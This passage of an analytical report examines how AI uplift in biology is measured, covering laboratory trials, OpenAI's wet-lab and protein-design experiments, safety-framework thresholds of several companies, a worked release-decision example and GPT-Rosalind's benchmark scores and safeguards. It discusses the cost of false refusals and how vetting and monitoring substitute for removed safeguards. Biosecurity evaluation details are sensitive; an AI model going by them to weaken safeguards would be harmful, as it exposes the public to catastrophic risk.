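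Experts also helped anyone in either group who got stuck, so the results don't show what people could do alone, and the help may have hidden some of the model's effect. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy for their purpose because the internet group could mostly do it. They recommend tasks that hardly anyone completes unaided. The Boston trial met that condition but had too few completions to compare. Both teams favour recording how far each person gets, which avoids some of this problem.

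The researchers' observations of people were the more useful part of the pilot. In earlier try-outs, they used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it often gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. A test that only marks answers right or wrong would not detect this delay.

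### OpenAI's experiments with GPT-5 and GPT-6 models

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports on work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard procedure for cloning, which means joining pieces of DNA and copying them in bacteria. Scientists tried the changes and gave the results to the model, which used them to propose more. The best combination yielded 79 times as many verified clones as the baseline procedure from the same amount of DNA.

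The scientists repeated the final comparison three times. This mattered because they had tried each idea only once in the initial screening, and many of the most promising ones did less well on retesting. The gain came from two changes. One gave a 36-fold improvement by itself, and the other gave a 2.6-fold improvement. The change with the smaller effect was more scientifically original, but OpenAI does not expect it to compete with simpler existing methods for most purposes.

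A second project aimed to make proteins more cheaply without growing living cells. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds, and robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran them. The cost per gram of protein fell 40% below the best earlier result. The project's preprint, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, adds that the yield rose 27%. These figures are for one protein. Of 12 others, only 6 were detectable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*. People still had to supervise changes to the procedure and the handling of materials.

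In November 2026 OpenAI moved on to designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, an early step in developing many drugs. Its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding for all five targets tested. GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' shapes, and specialised biology models then supplied the sequences and selected the candidates. The protein company Onava tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, contrasts this with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, though the two figures may come from different targets and tests. One target accounted for 18 of the 35 successes and another for only one, according to *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), from the small Japanese site oaoage.

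Redesigning existing antibodies went better. 凤凰网 reports that 128 of 182 new sequences for small antibodies (70%) bound their target, as did 179 of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies (66%). Higher rates are expected when the starting antibody already works. Besides binding its target, a drug must be stable and safe and have the intended effect in the body.

### Are benefits and hazards held to the same standard of proof?

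The five studies differ in almost everything that determines what they can prove.

| Study | Who did the laboratory work | What counted as success | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Completing three core tasks | Novices with the internet only |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Finishing a three-day task; confirmed proinsulin | Novices with the internet only |
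| OpenAI, cloning | Scientists | More verified clones | The baseline procedure |
| OpenAI, protein production | Robots, with human oversight | Lower cost per gram | The best earlier result |
| OpenAI, protein design | A protein company | Binding to a target | No group working without the model |

OpenAI's experiments show that some of the model's proposals work, and a few successful repeats are enough to establish that. They don't measure uplift, because no comparable team attempted the same work without the model. A good team with the budget for 36,000 reactions might also have cut the cost of the protein. The Boston trial used random assignment and fixed its measure of success in advance. By that standard, OpenAI has not yet shown that its models make scientists more productive.

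By OpenAI's standard, however, the Boston trial could have counted as a success. Its summary might have said, accurately, that novices with AI learned to grow human cells six days sooner, without mentioning that they were no more likely to finish the core work.

Some claims about hazards also rest on thin evidence. For example, no trial supported the AI Frontiers argument about spreading virologists' skills. Loose standards are therefore a problem for claims about both benefits and hazards, and how loose they are depends mostly on whether anyone has paid for a controlled trial.

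There is a case for acting on weaker evidence of hazard than of benefit, because an exaggerated benefit mostly wastes money, whereas a missed hazard could kill people. A conventional significance test works against this, because it assumes no effect until the data show one. That assumption is a sensible protection against useless drugs but a poor one against dangerous models. The harm from false refusals limits how far to take this argument.

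OpenAI treats its cloning result as evidence of both benefit and hazard. It chose a harmless system and says that a model able to improve laboratory procedures may have implications for biosecurity. People who already have laboratory skills are best placed to use such improvements, but both trials excluded them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, describes the evidence of uplift in laboratory tasks as mixed and suggests that the size of the uplift may depend on the user's expertise. It adds that experts in neighbouring fields might use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge. None of these five studies was a randomised trial with trained biologists, which would help to assess both the benefit and the hazard.

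### Old models and harmless tasks

Trials take so long that better models have usually appeared by the time the results come out. The Boston trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out the following February. By June 2026 SecureBio was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored higher on three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests than any model SecureBio had previously tested.

How much this matters depends on what limited people's performance. In DNA assembly, part of the problem was that the models gave wrong sequences and reagents, which a more accurate model could correct without any change in the user's skill. The trial's negative result for that task may therefore already be out of date. Better answers would help less where the problem was poor manual technique.

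The harmless tasks could bias the results in either direction. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified. A real project would also involve obtaining everything and making the stages work together, so success in the trial overstates what a novice could do alone. But participants could work only four hours a day, could not study at home, and had no help from other people, while a determined group would have none of those limits. The researchers caution against using their results to estimate the worst case.

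The usual argument for trials is that question-and-answer tests leave out manual skill. OpenAI's cloning project illustrates how much the handling of materials can affect yield, even with identical instructions. A robot followed the same procedures as the human scientists and got a similar relative improvement, but produced about a tenth as many bacterial colonies.

Manual skill explains only part of the results in the Boston trial. Cell culture depends heavily on careful technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet it was the core task at which most people succeeded and the one where the model group had its largest lead. DNA assembly relies more on choosing the right sequences and materials, and there the models gave no visible advantage. The gap between test scores and laboratory results therefore seems to come partly from missing skill and partly from wrong answers to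 questions the tests didn't cover.

### Deciding when uplift is large enough to matter

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Amazon researchers and outside specialists propose an explicit rule for when uplift counts as "material". The difference between groups must be statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for multiple comparisons, and it must be at least a tenth of the measuring scale. Both conditions must hold for plans people write with the model from the start and for plans they revise with it.

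The researchers applied the rule to hypothetical attack plans by 527 non-experts. In biology, specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of cases but found no material uplift. Only the radiological plans met the rule, and Amazon added safeguards and retested the model before wider release. The ratings of the plans' chances of success are expert opinion.

The Boston trial had no revision stage, but its results illustrate the rest of the rule. Among regular attenders, the 17-point lead in cell culture is large enough, but its P-value of 0.025 is above the 0.01 threshold required after correcting for five tasks, so the result would not count as material.

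Both conditions can miss an important increase. A rise in the success rate from 1% to 8% is an eightfold increase, but a difference of only seven percentage points. The significance condition also makes it easier for a model to pass when the trial is small. With five people in each group, as at Los Alamos, even three successes in one group and none in the other would not be statistically significant.

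A more cautious rule would set the largest acceptable uplift in advance and require the whole confidence interval to fall below it. Based on the main result of the Boston trial, the models would pass if the limit were a threefold increase but fail if it were twofold. A model tested only in a small, uninformative trial would fail by default, which gives its developer a reason to run a larger one.

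Someone would still have to choose the limit, and Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that the definition of uplift should follow from an explicit description of the person who might do harm, including their motives and resources. The relevant measure might be whether one such person can finish at all with poor equipment, or how much another can produce. They accept that nobody can run a laboratory trial for every new model, so they suggest running one or more large trials, identifying exactly where a model helps people, and turning those points into cheap tests for later models. Scores on these tests would have a measured connection to what people managed in a laboratory, which scores on VCT and ProtocolQA still lack.

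## How company safety frameworks treat benefits

Companies release new models every few months, much faster than anyone can run a laboratory trial, so they usually have to make release decisions without a good estimate of uplift. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have each published a safety framework, a set of rules for handling models that might help someone cause a catastrophe. The rules mostly concern risk, but benefits can affect a decision at certain points, which differ by company.

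### Thresholds and their baselines

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A Critical model creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind. In biology, a model counts as High if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating known threats.

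Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has Critical Capability Levels for severe risks and, since April 2026, lower Tracked Capability Levels for some risks that are significant but not severe. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes, describes scenarios that could lead to them, and rates a model by how much it would contribute to a scenario. Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February, as a comprehensive rewrite, and the company had amended it three times by the end of May.

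For its High biology threshold, OpenAI compares people using the model with people using the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's misuse levels use a baseline without generative AI. Because these baselines are fixed, a model doesn't drop below a threshold when a rival releases an equally capable one. But both companies consider rivals' current models when they judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a rival's release can still affect which safeguards a model needs.

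### Ceilings, comparisons with rivals, and weighing

The frameworks contain three kinds of rule. A ceiling limits risk however large the benefit. A marginal-risk comparison measures only the risk a release would add to that from models rivals already offer. A weighing rule compares the benefits of a release directly with its harms.

OpenAI's main rule sets a ceiling on risk. The company won't deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges this from the model's capability, the ways it could cause harm, the strength of the safeguards, and the risk already present from other companies' models, but not from the model's benefits. A Critical model also needs sufficient safeguards during development, and OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified them. The company was rewriting the framework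 in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it still applied the "sufficiently minimize" test to Astra, its first model at the Critical cyber level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

Meta's 2025 framework said the company would "stop development" if a model reached critical risk and Meta could not mitigate it. The matching sentence in the current version refers to a table of measures instead of stating the consequence. The current version also says Meta would develop or deploy a model that substantially contributes to a catastrophic scenario once it has put safeguards in place and validated them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, eight company policies have conditions for halting development, while twelve have rules on accountability.

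Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind attaches a probability to any of its limits. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk, but the framework leaves the pass mark for each safeguard to be chosen case by case. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that without a stated level of assurance, the document "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism is fair, because two people could both accept the rule while one would tolerate a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in a million.

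Both companies consider rivals' releases in their ordinary assessments. Google DeepMind reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. OpenAI has its Safety Advisory Group consider other companies' deployments, and a separate clause covers lowering OpenAI's safeguards after a rival's release.

Google DeepMind has the clearest rule for weighing benefits against risks. A model that reaches one of its critical levels normally needs the recommended protection against weight theft. The company can accept less if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". For a model that could be misused, it must separately find that the risk remaining after deployment safeguards is acceptable. Anyone can remove the safeguards from open weights, so this condition would be hard to meet unless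 rival models already offered similar help. Google DeepMind also considers "costs to innovation" when it recommends security levels. In cybersecurity, it concludes that these costs probably rule out anything stricter than its current recommendation.

The other companies consider benefits in smaller ways. OpenAI's advisory group tries to recommend the least disruptive measures that still address the risk, so benefits can affect its choice between two adequate safeguards. Meta records a model's anticipated benefits, intended uses and expected abilities at the start of a project to help choose comparable models for tracking risk. Anthropic's non-binding plans from 2024 included adjusted safeguards for some partners, whom it would vet for trustworthiness and for "the beneficial nature of their use-case". Under those plans, the benefits of a vaccine laboratory's work would count in decisions about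 its own access, even if they didn't affect what the public could use.

### Who decides and what they publish

OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend against a release but can't block it. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

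| Company | Where benefits come in | Decision and oversight | What it undertakes to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Choosing between adequate safeguards | Chief executive or delegate decides; the board can reverse | Scope of testing, results, reasons for release, and safeguards for models above High |
| Anthropic | Vetting partners for adjusted safeguards (2024 plan) | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of risk reports and approves the reviewers | Risk reports covering all deployed models; safety goals |
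| Google DeepMind | Open release of weights; keeping safeguards proportionate | An "appropriate governance function" | No set public report; aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |
| Meta | Anticipated benefits recorded at the start | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | A report on risks, test results, safeguards and reasons for release |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, gained new powers in April 2026 related to the review of risk reports. Meta's reports must also include results from comparable models, and human expert baselines where available and relevant. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) adds that the reports will cover the limitations the company is still working on. OpenAI and Meta can redact their reports, for example to protect trade secrets.

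OpenAI also undertakes to publish any other information that was decisive for a deployment. If a model's expected benefits tipped the decision, that should include them. Otherwise, an outsider can learn a good deal from these reports about the risk side of a decision and very little about how much good the company expected the release to do. (Legal duties are a separate matter, which OpenAI (2026) covers in its own Frontier Governance Framework.)

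### A release decision with invented numbers

Suppose a company has a model that scores well above the expert baseline on a laboratory troubleshooting test. It has to choose between public release without safeguards, public release with safeguards, and trusted access. Every number in this example is invented:

- Ten million legitimate users would gain $100 a year each on average, or $1 billion in total. Of this, $200 million would go to 100,000 specialists, who would gain $2,000 each.
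- One user in a million has harmful intent, which makes ten people.
- Full help from the model adds 1 in 10,000 to each such person's chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year.
- A catastrophe does $500 billion of harm.

Without safeguards, all ten get help. With safeguards, one in ten gets help, and legitimate users lose a tenth of their benefit to false refusals. Under trusted access, only the specialists can use the model, and one in a hundred people with harmful intent passes the vetting.

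The yearly chance of a catastrophe comes from the same multiplication as the earlier estimate of extra attacks. For release with safeguards, the chance is 10 × 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Multiplying by $500 billion gives an expected harm of $50 million a year.

| Option | Benefit per year | Added chance of catastrophe per year | Expected harm per year | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
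| Public, no safeguards | $1,000 million | 1 in 1,000 | $500 million | $500 million |
| Public, with safeguards | $900 million | 1 in 10,000 | $50 million | $850 million |
| Trusted access | $200 million | 1 in 100,000 | $5 million | $195 million |

A company that weighs benefit against harm would release the model publicly with safeguards, because that option has the largest net benefit. A company that limits the risk to 1 in 50,000 a year would have to choose trusted access, the only option below that limit.

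Now suppose a rival has already released an equally capable open-weight model, so all ten people can get the same help elsewhere. If a company applies the limit of 1 in 50,000 only to the risk it adds, every option would pass, because none adds any risk. The company could then pick the option with the largest benefit, public release without safeguards. The model and its test score are the same in all three cases.

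Google DeepMind and OpenAI both describe comparing a new release with a rival's model when assessing risk, but neither describes doing so for benefits. A company that counts only the harm its release adds should also count only the benefit it adds. If people with harmful intent can use the rival's model, so can everyone else, and most of the $1 billion in benefit would be available without the new release.

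### The added chance of success

The least certain input in the example is how much the model adds to an attacker's chance of success. If everything else stays the same, weighing leads to these choices:

| Added chance for each person who gets help | Choice with the largest net benefit |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 45,000 | Public, no safeguards |
| Between 1 in 45,000 and about 1 in 640 | Public, with safeguards |
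| Between about 1 in 640 and 1 in 250 | Trusted access |
| Above 1 in 250 | Withhold the model |

So every possible decision falls within a less than two hundredfold range of the added chance, and existing evidence can't narrow the added chance down nearly that far. If the model doubles a person's chance of success, the company should withhold it when the unaided chance is 1 in 100, and release it without safeguards when the unaided chance is 1 in 100,000. Nobody has a good measurement of the unaided chance, and the doubling is itself a guess. Even for harmless tasks, the Boston trial could not rule out that mid-2025 models lowered novices' success rate, or that they more than doubled it.

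The number of people with harmful intent and the size of the catastrophe matter just as much, because the three quantities are multiplied together and a tenfold error in any of them changes the expected harm tenfold. The size of the harm could easily be off by that much. A million deaths, valued at $5 million each, would come to $5 trillion, ten times the figure in the example. The benefit is easier to estimate, since a company can count its users and ask them what the model is worth to them.

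A ceiling removes the need to put a value on a catastrophe, but whether a release stays under it still depends on the added chance of success, which the troubleshooting score hardly helps to estimate. If that chance were 1 in 1,000, even trusted access would exceed the ceiling of 1 in 50,000. If it were 1 in 100,000, public release with safeguards would stay under it.

### Should benefits ever outweigh a catastrophic risk?

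One argument for a ceiling is that nobody can learn from experience whether they have estimated the risk of a rare catastrophe correctly. Even without safeguards, the model in the example would probably go decades without causing one. Each year without a catastrophe would look like evidence that the release was safe, but a yearly risk ten times higher would usually produce the same result. A developer that had underestimated the risk might find out only when it was too late to correct the mistake. OpenAI tracks only capabilities whose worst harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and trial and error works worst for these.

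The other main argument is that the company that makes the estimate profits from release. It collects part of the benefit every year, while people outside the company would bear nearly all of the harm. With weighing, a small change in the estimate can change the decision. A developer that wanted to release the example model without safeguards would only need to estimate the added chance at 1 in 50,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and no existing trial could disprove that estimate. At OpenAI, the chief executive can both accept the remaining risk and approve the release.

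A self-interested developer can also get around a ceiling by choosing a low estimate, and it may not even need to if the limit is a phrase like "sufficiently minimize". Still, developers don't always choose speed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks that summer and kept its largest planned run on hold while it improved its safeguards. But a company that pauses voluntarily can also decide not to. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy makes a similar distinction, clarifying that the company is free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. Ceilings constrain developers most effectively when outsiders can check them, as with a rule that a developer can't release a model until a named outside group has tried and failed to break its safeguards.

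The case for weighing benefits against harms is that withholding a useful model also does harm. In the example, the ceiling leads the company to give up $700 million of benefit a year to avoid $45 million of expected harm. If the difference were all in lives saved, valued at $5 million each, the ceiling would result in 131 more deaths a year. These deaths would be as real as those from an attack, though the victims would be hard to identify because nobody knows which patients a delayed drug would have saved.

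OpenAI makes this kind of argument about cybersecurity. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. In a separate cybersecurity plan, OpenAI argues that advanced cyber capabilities are unlikely to stay within a few American companies for long. If so, attackers may find a flaw next year that defenders miss this year, and delaying a model would use up some of the time defenders have.

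This is a good argument for getting strong models to defenders, but a weaker one for releasing them to everyone. OpenAI itself proposes wider access for trusted users, and a hospital's security team doesn't need the general public to have the same model. Delay also matters less in some fields than in others. If a drug is delayed by six months, the patients who die in that time are a real loss, but the drug still arrives, whereas a pandemic can't be undone. However, vetting tends to favour large institutions, so a small clinic or an unpaid maintainer of widely used software might be refused access or never apply.

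The strongest position seems to be to set a ceiling that rules out the most dangerous options, then weigh benefits against risks to choose among the rest. In the example, this would still mean trusted access. But if better safeguards let only one person in a hundred through, public release would carry the same risk as trusted access and more than four times the benefit, so the company should switch. This approach gives developers a reason to improve their safeguards and reduce false refusals, since either change makes a wider release possible or more useful. OpenAI's written rules come fairly close to this approach, except that nobody outside the company knows where the ceiling is.

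### Adjusting safeguards after a rival's release

The most disputed rule is OpenAI's clause on marginal risk, from April 2025. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

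Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously said it would not release anything above "medium risk". The clause is somewhat narrower than that, since it permits weaker safeguards rather than release itself, and only under the conditions above. Still, another company's actions can now change a limit that used to depend only on OpenAI's own model.

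Such a clause is sensible because strict refusals mainly inconvenience legitimate users if an attacker can download an equally capable model elsewhere and remove its safeguards. Similarly, Google DeepMind believes its recommended security levels for protecting model weights will be effective only if the whole field applies them.

The trouble is that OpenAI could keep its safeguards stricter than a rival's and still add a lot of risk. Return to the ten people with harmful intent, and suppose the rival's safeguards let half of them through while OpenAI's let through one in ten. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently, the share who get help from at least one model is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 55%. Now suppose OpenAI loosens its safeguards until they let through four in ten, which is still stricter than the rival. The share rises to 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70%. That is about a quarter more people getting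 help. (If everyone who could get past OpenAI's safeguards could also get past the rival's, loosening them would add nothing. The truth is probably somewhere in between.)

The condition about overall risk therefore matters most, and it is also the hardest to check. OpenAI would need to know how often a rival's safeguards fail and whether the same people would get past both companies' safeguards. Rivals have little reason to share that information. "Meaningfully" is also undefined, and several companies could each make an adjustment that seemed too small to matter. The requirement to stay stricter than the rival should stop companies from undercutting one another indefinitely, but it would let them all gradually lower their standards towards those of the least careful company.

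The requirement to acknowledge a change publicly also has a gap, because it applies only when OpenAI formally lowers the safeguards it requires. The Safety Advisory Group already considers rivals' models when it routinely judges whether safeguards are sufficient, so a rival's release could influence that judgement without any announcement. Google DeepMind has no separate clause for rivals' models. It treats them as one factor in assessing the remaining risk, and it doesn't have to announce when that factor has made a difference or stay stricter than the rival.

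A rival might also fix its safeguards or withdraw its model a month later. A company that had loosened its own safeguards in response could then tighten them again, but if it had responded by releasing open weights, it could not take them back.

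## GPT-Rosalind: a biology model for vetted organisations

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's series of language models for biology and drug research, available only to organisations that pass its checks. The first model came out in April 2026, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 followed in June, and GPT-Rosalind-6 in October. The June model is the best case study because OpenAI built it by further training GPT-5.5, its flagship general model, on life-science data. Comparing the two models shows fairly directly how training for beneficial research affected the scores OpenAI uses to look for danger.

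The hoped-for benefit is faster drug development. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) relays the company's figures: a new drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from the choice of a biological target to approval in the United States, and nine out of ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail to win approval. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the company argues that improvements at the earliest stages compound later on. Its evidence in April included a test with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company that supplied unpublished RNA sequences and 57 past scores from human experts. The best of ten attempts by the model ranked above the 95th percentile of experts at predicting what a sequence does, and around the 84th at writing new ones. (Counting the best of ten flatters the model if each expert's score came from a single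 attempt.)

### One skill under two headings

OpenAI's system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has four tests of beneficial capabilities and six "preparedness" tests, which look for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm.

| Test | Heading | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | Beneficial | 25.1% | 27.5% | +2.4 |
| Genomics | Beneficial | 20.4% | 21.6% | +1.2 |
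| LifeSciBench | Beneficial | 58.8% | 63.4% | +4.6 |
| Labwork Bench | Beneficial | 55.8% | 63.2% | +7.4 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Preparedness | 44.1% | 53.3% | +9.2 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Preparedness | 78.3% | 81.1% | +2.8 |
| Protein binding | Preparedness | 0.4% | 3.1% | +2.7 |
| DNA design | Preparedness | 13.8% | 13.6% | −0.2 |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Preparedness | 37.3% | 36.4% | −0.9 |
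| SecureBio virology questions | Preparedness | 53.7% | 51.2% | −2.5 |

Labwork Bench and TroubleshootingBench look very similar. Labwork Bench tests whether a model can connect a change in a laboratory protocol to the experiment's result, for purposes ranging from troubleshooting to optimisation. TroubleshootingBench tests whether a model can identify what went wrong in procedures that scientists wrote down from their own work. Both use real protocols that OpenAI keeps private. Of the ten tests, scores rose most on TroubleshootingBench, which is under the risk heading.

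OpenAI says the preparedness tests measure capabilities that are "related but distinct" from those in the research tasks it set out to improve. The company does use the two sets of results differently, treating one as a measure of the product and comparing the other with thresholds for severe harm. But the claim that the skills themselves are distinct is hard to defend for this pair of tests. If troubleshooting for research were a separate skill from the troubleshooting that worries OpenAI, the extra training should have raised the Labwork Bench score and left the TroubleshootingBench score about the same.

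OpenAI has also treated other skills as both benefits and hazards. In April, it presented the ability to predict what an RNA sequence does as a benefit. In June, it justified the protein-binding test by saying that offensive capabilities probably require "expert sequence-to-function knowledge". Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes a later example, a test called Bio-Probe in which a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI uses it to explore whether a model could help researchers choose what to test, but lists it among the card's biosecurity evaluations.

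OpenAI did not specifically train GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology, and its virology score fell slightly while its general troubleshooting score improved. A developer might therefore be able to improve a model for most biologists without making it much better at virology. The two scores don't fully separate virology from other biology, though, because virologists were among the scientists OpenAI asked to write protocols for TroubleshootingBench. The model also still scored 51.2% on the virology questions, more than twice the median expert's score.

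### How much could be noise?

OpenAI writes that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every preparedness test except virology, but its tables also show small declines on ProtocolQA and DNA design. The DNA design decline is trivial, since the scores correspond to 75 successes on 550 prompts for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and 76 for GPT-5.5.

The larger changes can be compared with a rough estimate of sampling error. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is about √(p(1 − p)/n). For GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on the 156 questions of TroubleshootingBench, that is √(0.533 × 0.467/156), or 4.0 percentage points. GPT-5.5's is about the same. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is √(4.0² + 4.0²) = 5.6 points, and doubling it gives a 95% margin of about 11 points.

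| Test | Questions | Change (points) | Rough 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | +9.2 | ±11 |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | −0.9 | ±13 |
| SecureBio virology questions | 350 | −2.5 | ±7 |

On this crude measure, chance in the selection of questions could explain all three changes. But the gain on TroubleshootingBench is probably real, because both models answered the same questions. An unusually hard set would have lowered both scores, so much of the noise cancels out. If the models' results on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, the margin shrinks to about 8 points, which is less than the gain. OpenAI also seems to have averaged repeated runs, since 53.31% of 156 is not a whole number of questions, and averaging reduces the effect of chance in each run. However, the questions come in threes from 52 protocols, so they contain less independent information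 than 156 unrelated questions.

The flat ProtocolQA score is only weak evidence that the model got no better at fixing published protocols, because a 108-question test could easily miss a true improvement of 10 points.

OpenAI does not say how many questions Labwork Bench has. By the crude method, the test would need about 340 for a gap of 7.4 points to exceed the margin. The published evidence that the new model is more helpful in the laboratory is therefore no firmer than the evidence that it is more hazardous. LifeSciBench covers six areas of research work, from handling evidence to communicating results, and uses outside experts as judges. Its scores call for further caution, since OpenAI says it uses the benchmark to guide the model's development, and scores tend to rise faster than the underlying skill when a developer does this.

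GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing power to answer, scored 49.6% on TroubleshootingBench, so using more computing power achieved over half of the gain from special training. On the tacit-knowledge test, a 2.8-point rise put GPT-Rosalind-5.5 above the experts' consensus baseline of 80%, which GPT-5.5 had just missed. Passing the baseline did not change the model's classification, because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as High capability in biology.

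### Levels of concern for protein binding and DNA design

The protein-binding test gives a model five very similar candidate proteins for the same spot on a target. AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures, rated all five as likely binders, but only one bound in the laboratory. The tested model has a computer and a web browser, but OpenAI does not tell it how many of the five bind. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 succeeded within four tries on 3.13% of the problems.

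OpenAI's general reason for setting the level of concern at 50% is that errors compound from step to step, and the arithmetic supports this. If each of ten steps works half the time, all ten will work about once in a thousand attempts, compared with about once in three if each step works 90% of the time.

But a laboratory can repeat a step that fails. In the November 2026 experiments on protein design, only 10.9% of the tested designs bound their targets, but OpenAI reported evidence of binding for all five. At that rate, someone who tests 20 designs has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that works. Designing a protein is a different task from picking the real binder out of five lookalikes, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, OpenAI presented a success rate far below 50% as an advance, and such a rate would presumably also be good enough for someone with worse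 intentions.

The format also makes it possible to score well by guessing. If a correct answer means naming the one real binder and no others, a model that knew nothing about proteins but always named one candidate at random would be right one time in five. Over four independent tries, it would succeed on 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of the problems, which is above the 50% level of concern. The actual scores are so much lower that the models must usually have marked several candidates or none. A future model could cross the 50% line simply by guessing that each set has one binder, so the low scores so far are weak reassurance.

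The DNA test starts from random sequences of 3,000 base pairs. The model must rewrite each one so that a particular transcription factor, a protein that helps switch genes on or off, binds to it strongly. Other programs predict the binding, and OpenAI compares the model's sequence with one from Ledidi, a free design program. OpenAI set an 80% win rate against Ledidi as the threshold for significant DNA design capabilities, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 won 13.64% of the time.

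This comparison takes marginal risk into account, since a model that usually does worse than a free program offers little to anyone who can run that program. OpenAI says it chose Ledidi because the program had done well in a published comparison of design methods, but gives no reason for choosing 80%. The test also misses the help a model could give beginners by explaining how to run Ledidi, even if the model never outperformed it.

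### What OpenAI released, and to whom

OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, but still trained it to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. For its widely available models, the company also runs automated monitors that can block an answer as the model produces it, but it chose not to use them for GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

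The main safeguard is customer vetting. OpenAI checks whether an applicant has a legitimate mission, a credible use for the model, suitable governance and the ability to control access. Applicants outside government also go through business verification and compliance screening. Customers must restrict the model to authorised people who need it, give each person no more access than necessary, and have controls against insider misuse.

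After that, OpenAI relies on monitoring for signs of weapons work, unauthorised access or use that doesn't fit the customer's approved purpose. It uses automated classifiers, account-level signals, information from the customer and sometimes specialist review. It can ask for explanations, narrow a customer's access or revoke it. The Safety Advisory Group approved the safeguards plan, finding that it "sufficiently mitigates" the risks of severe harm.

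OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public but limited GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to vetted organisations. Test scores do little to explain this, since OpenAI treated both models as High capability in biology and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored slightly lower on virology. The models differ more in what they will do for a user. The vetting mainly replaces safeguards that OpenAI removed from GPT-Rosalind-5.5, rather than guarding against a new level of ability.

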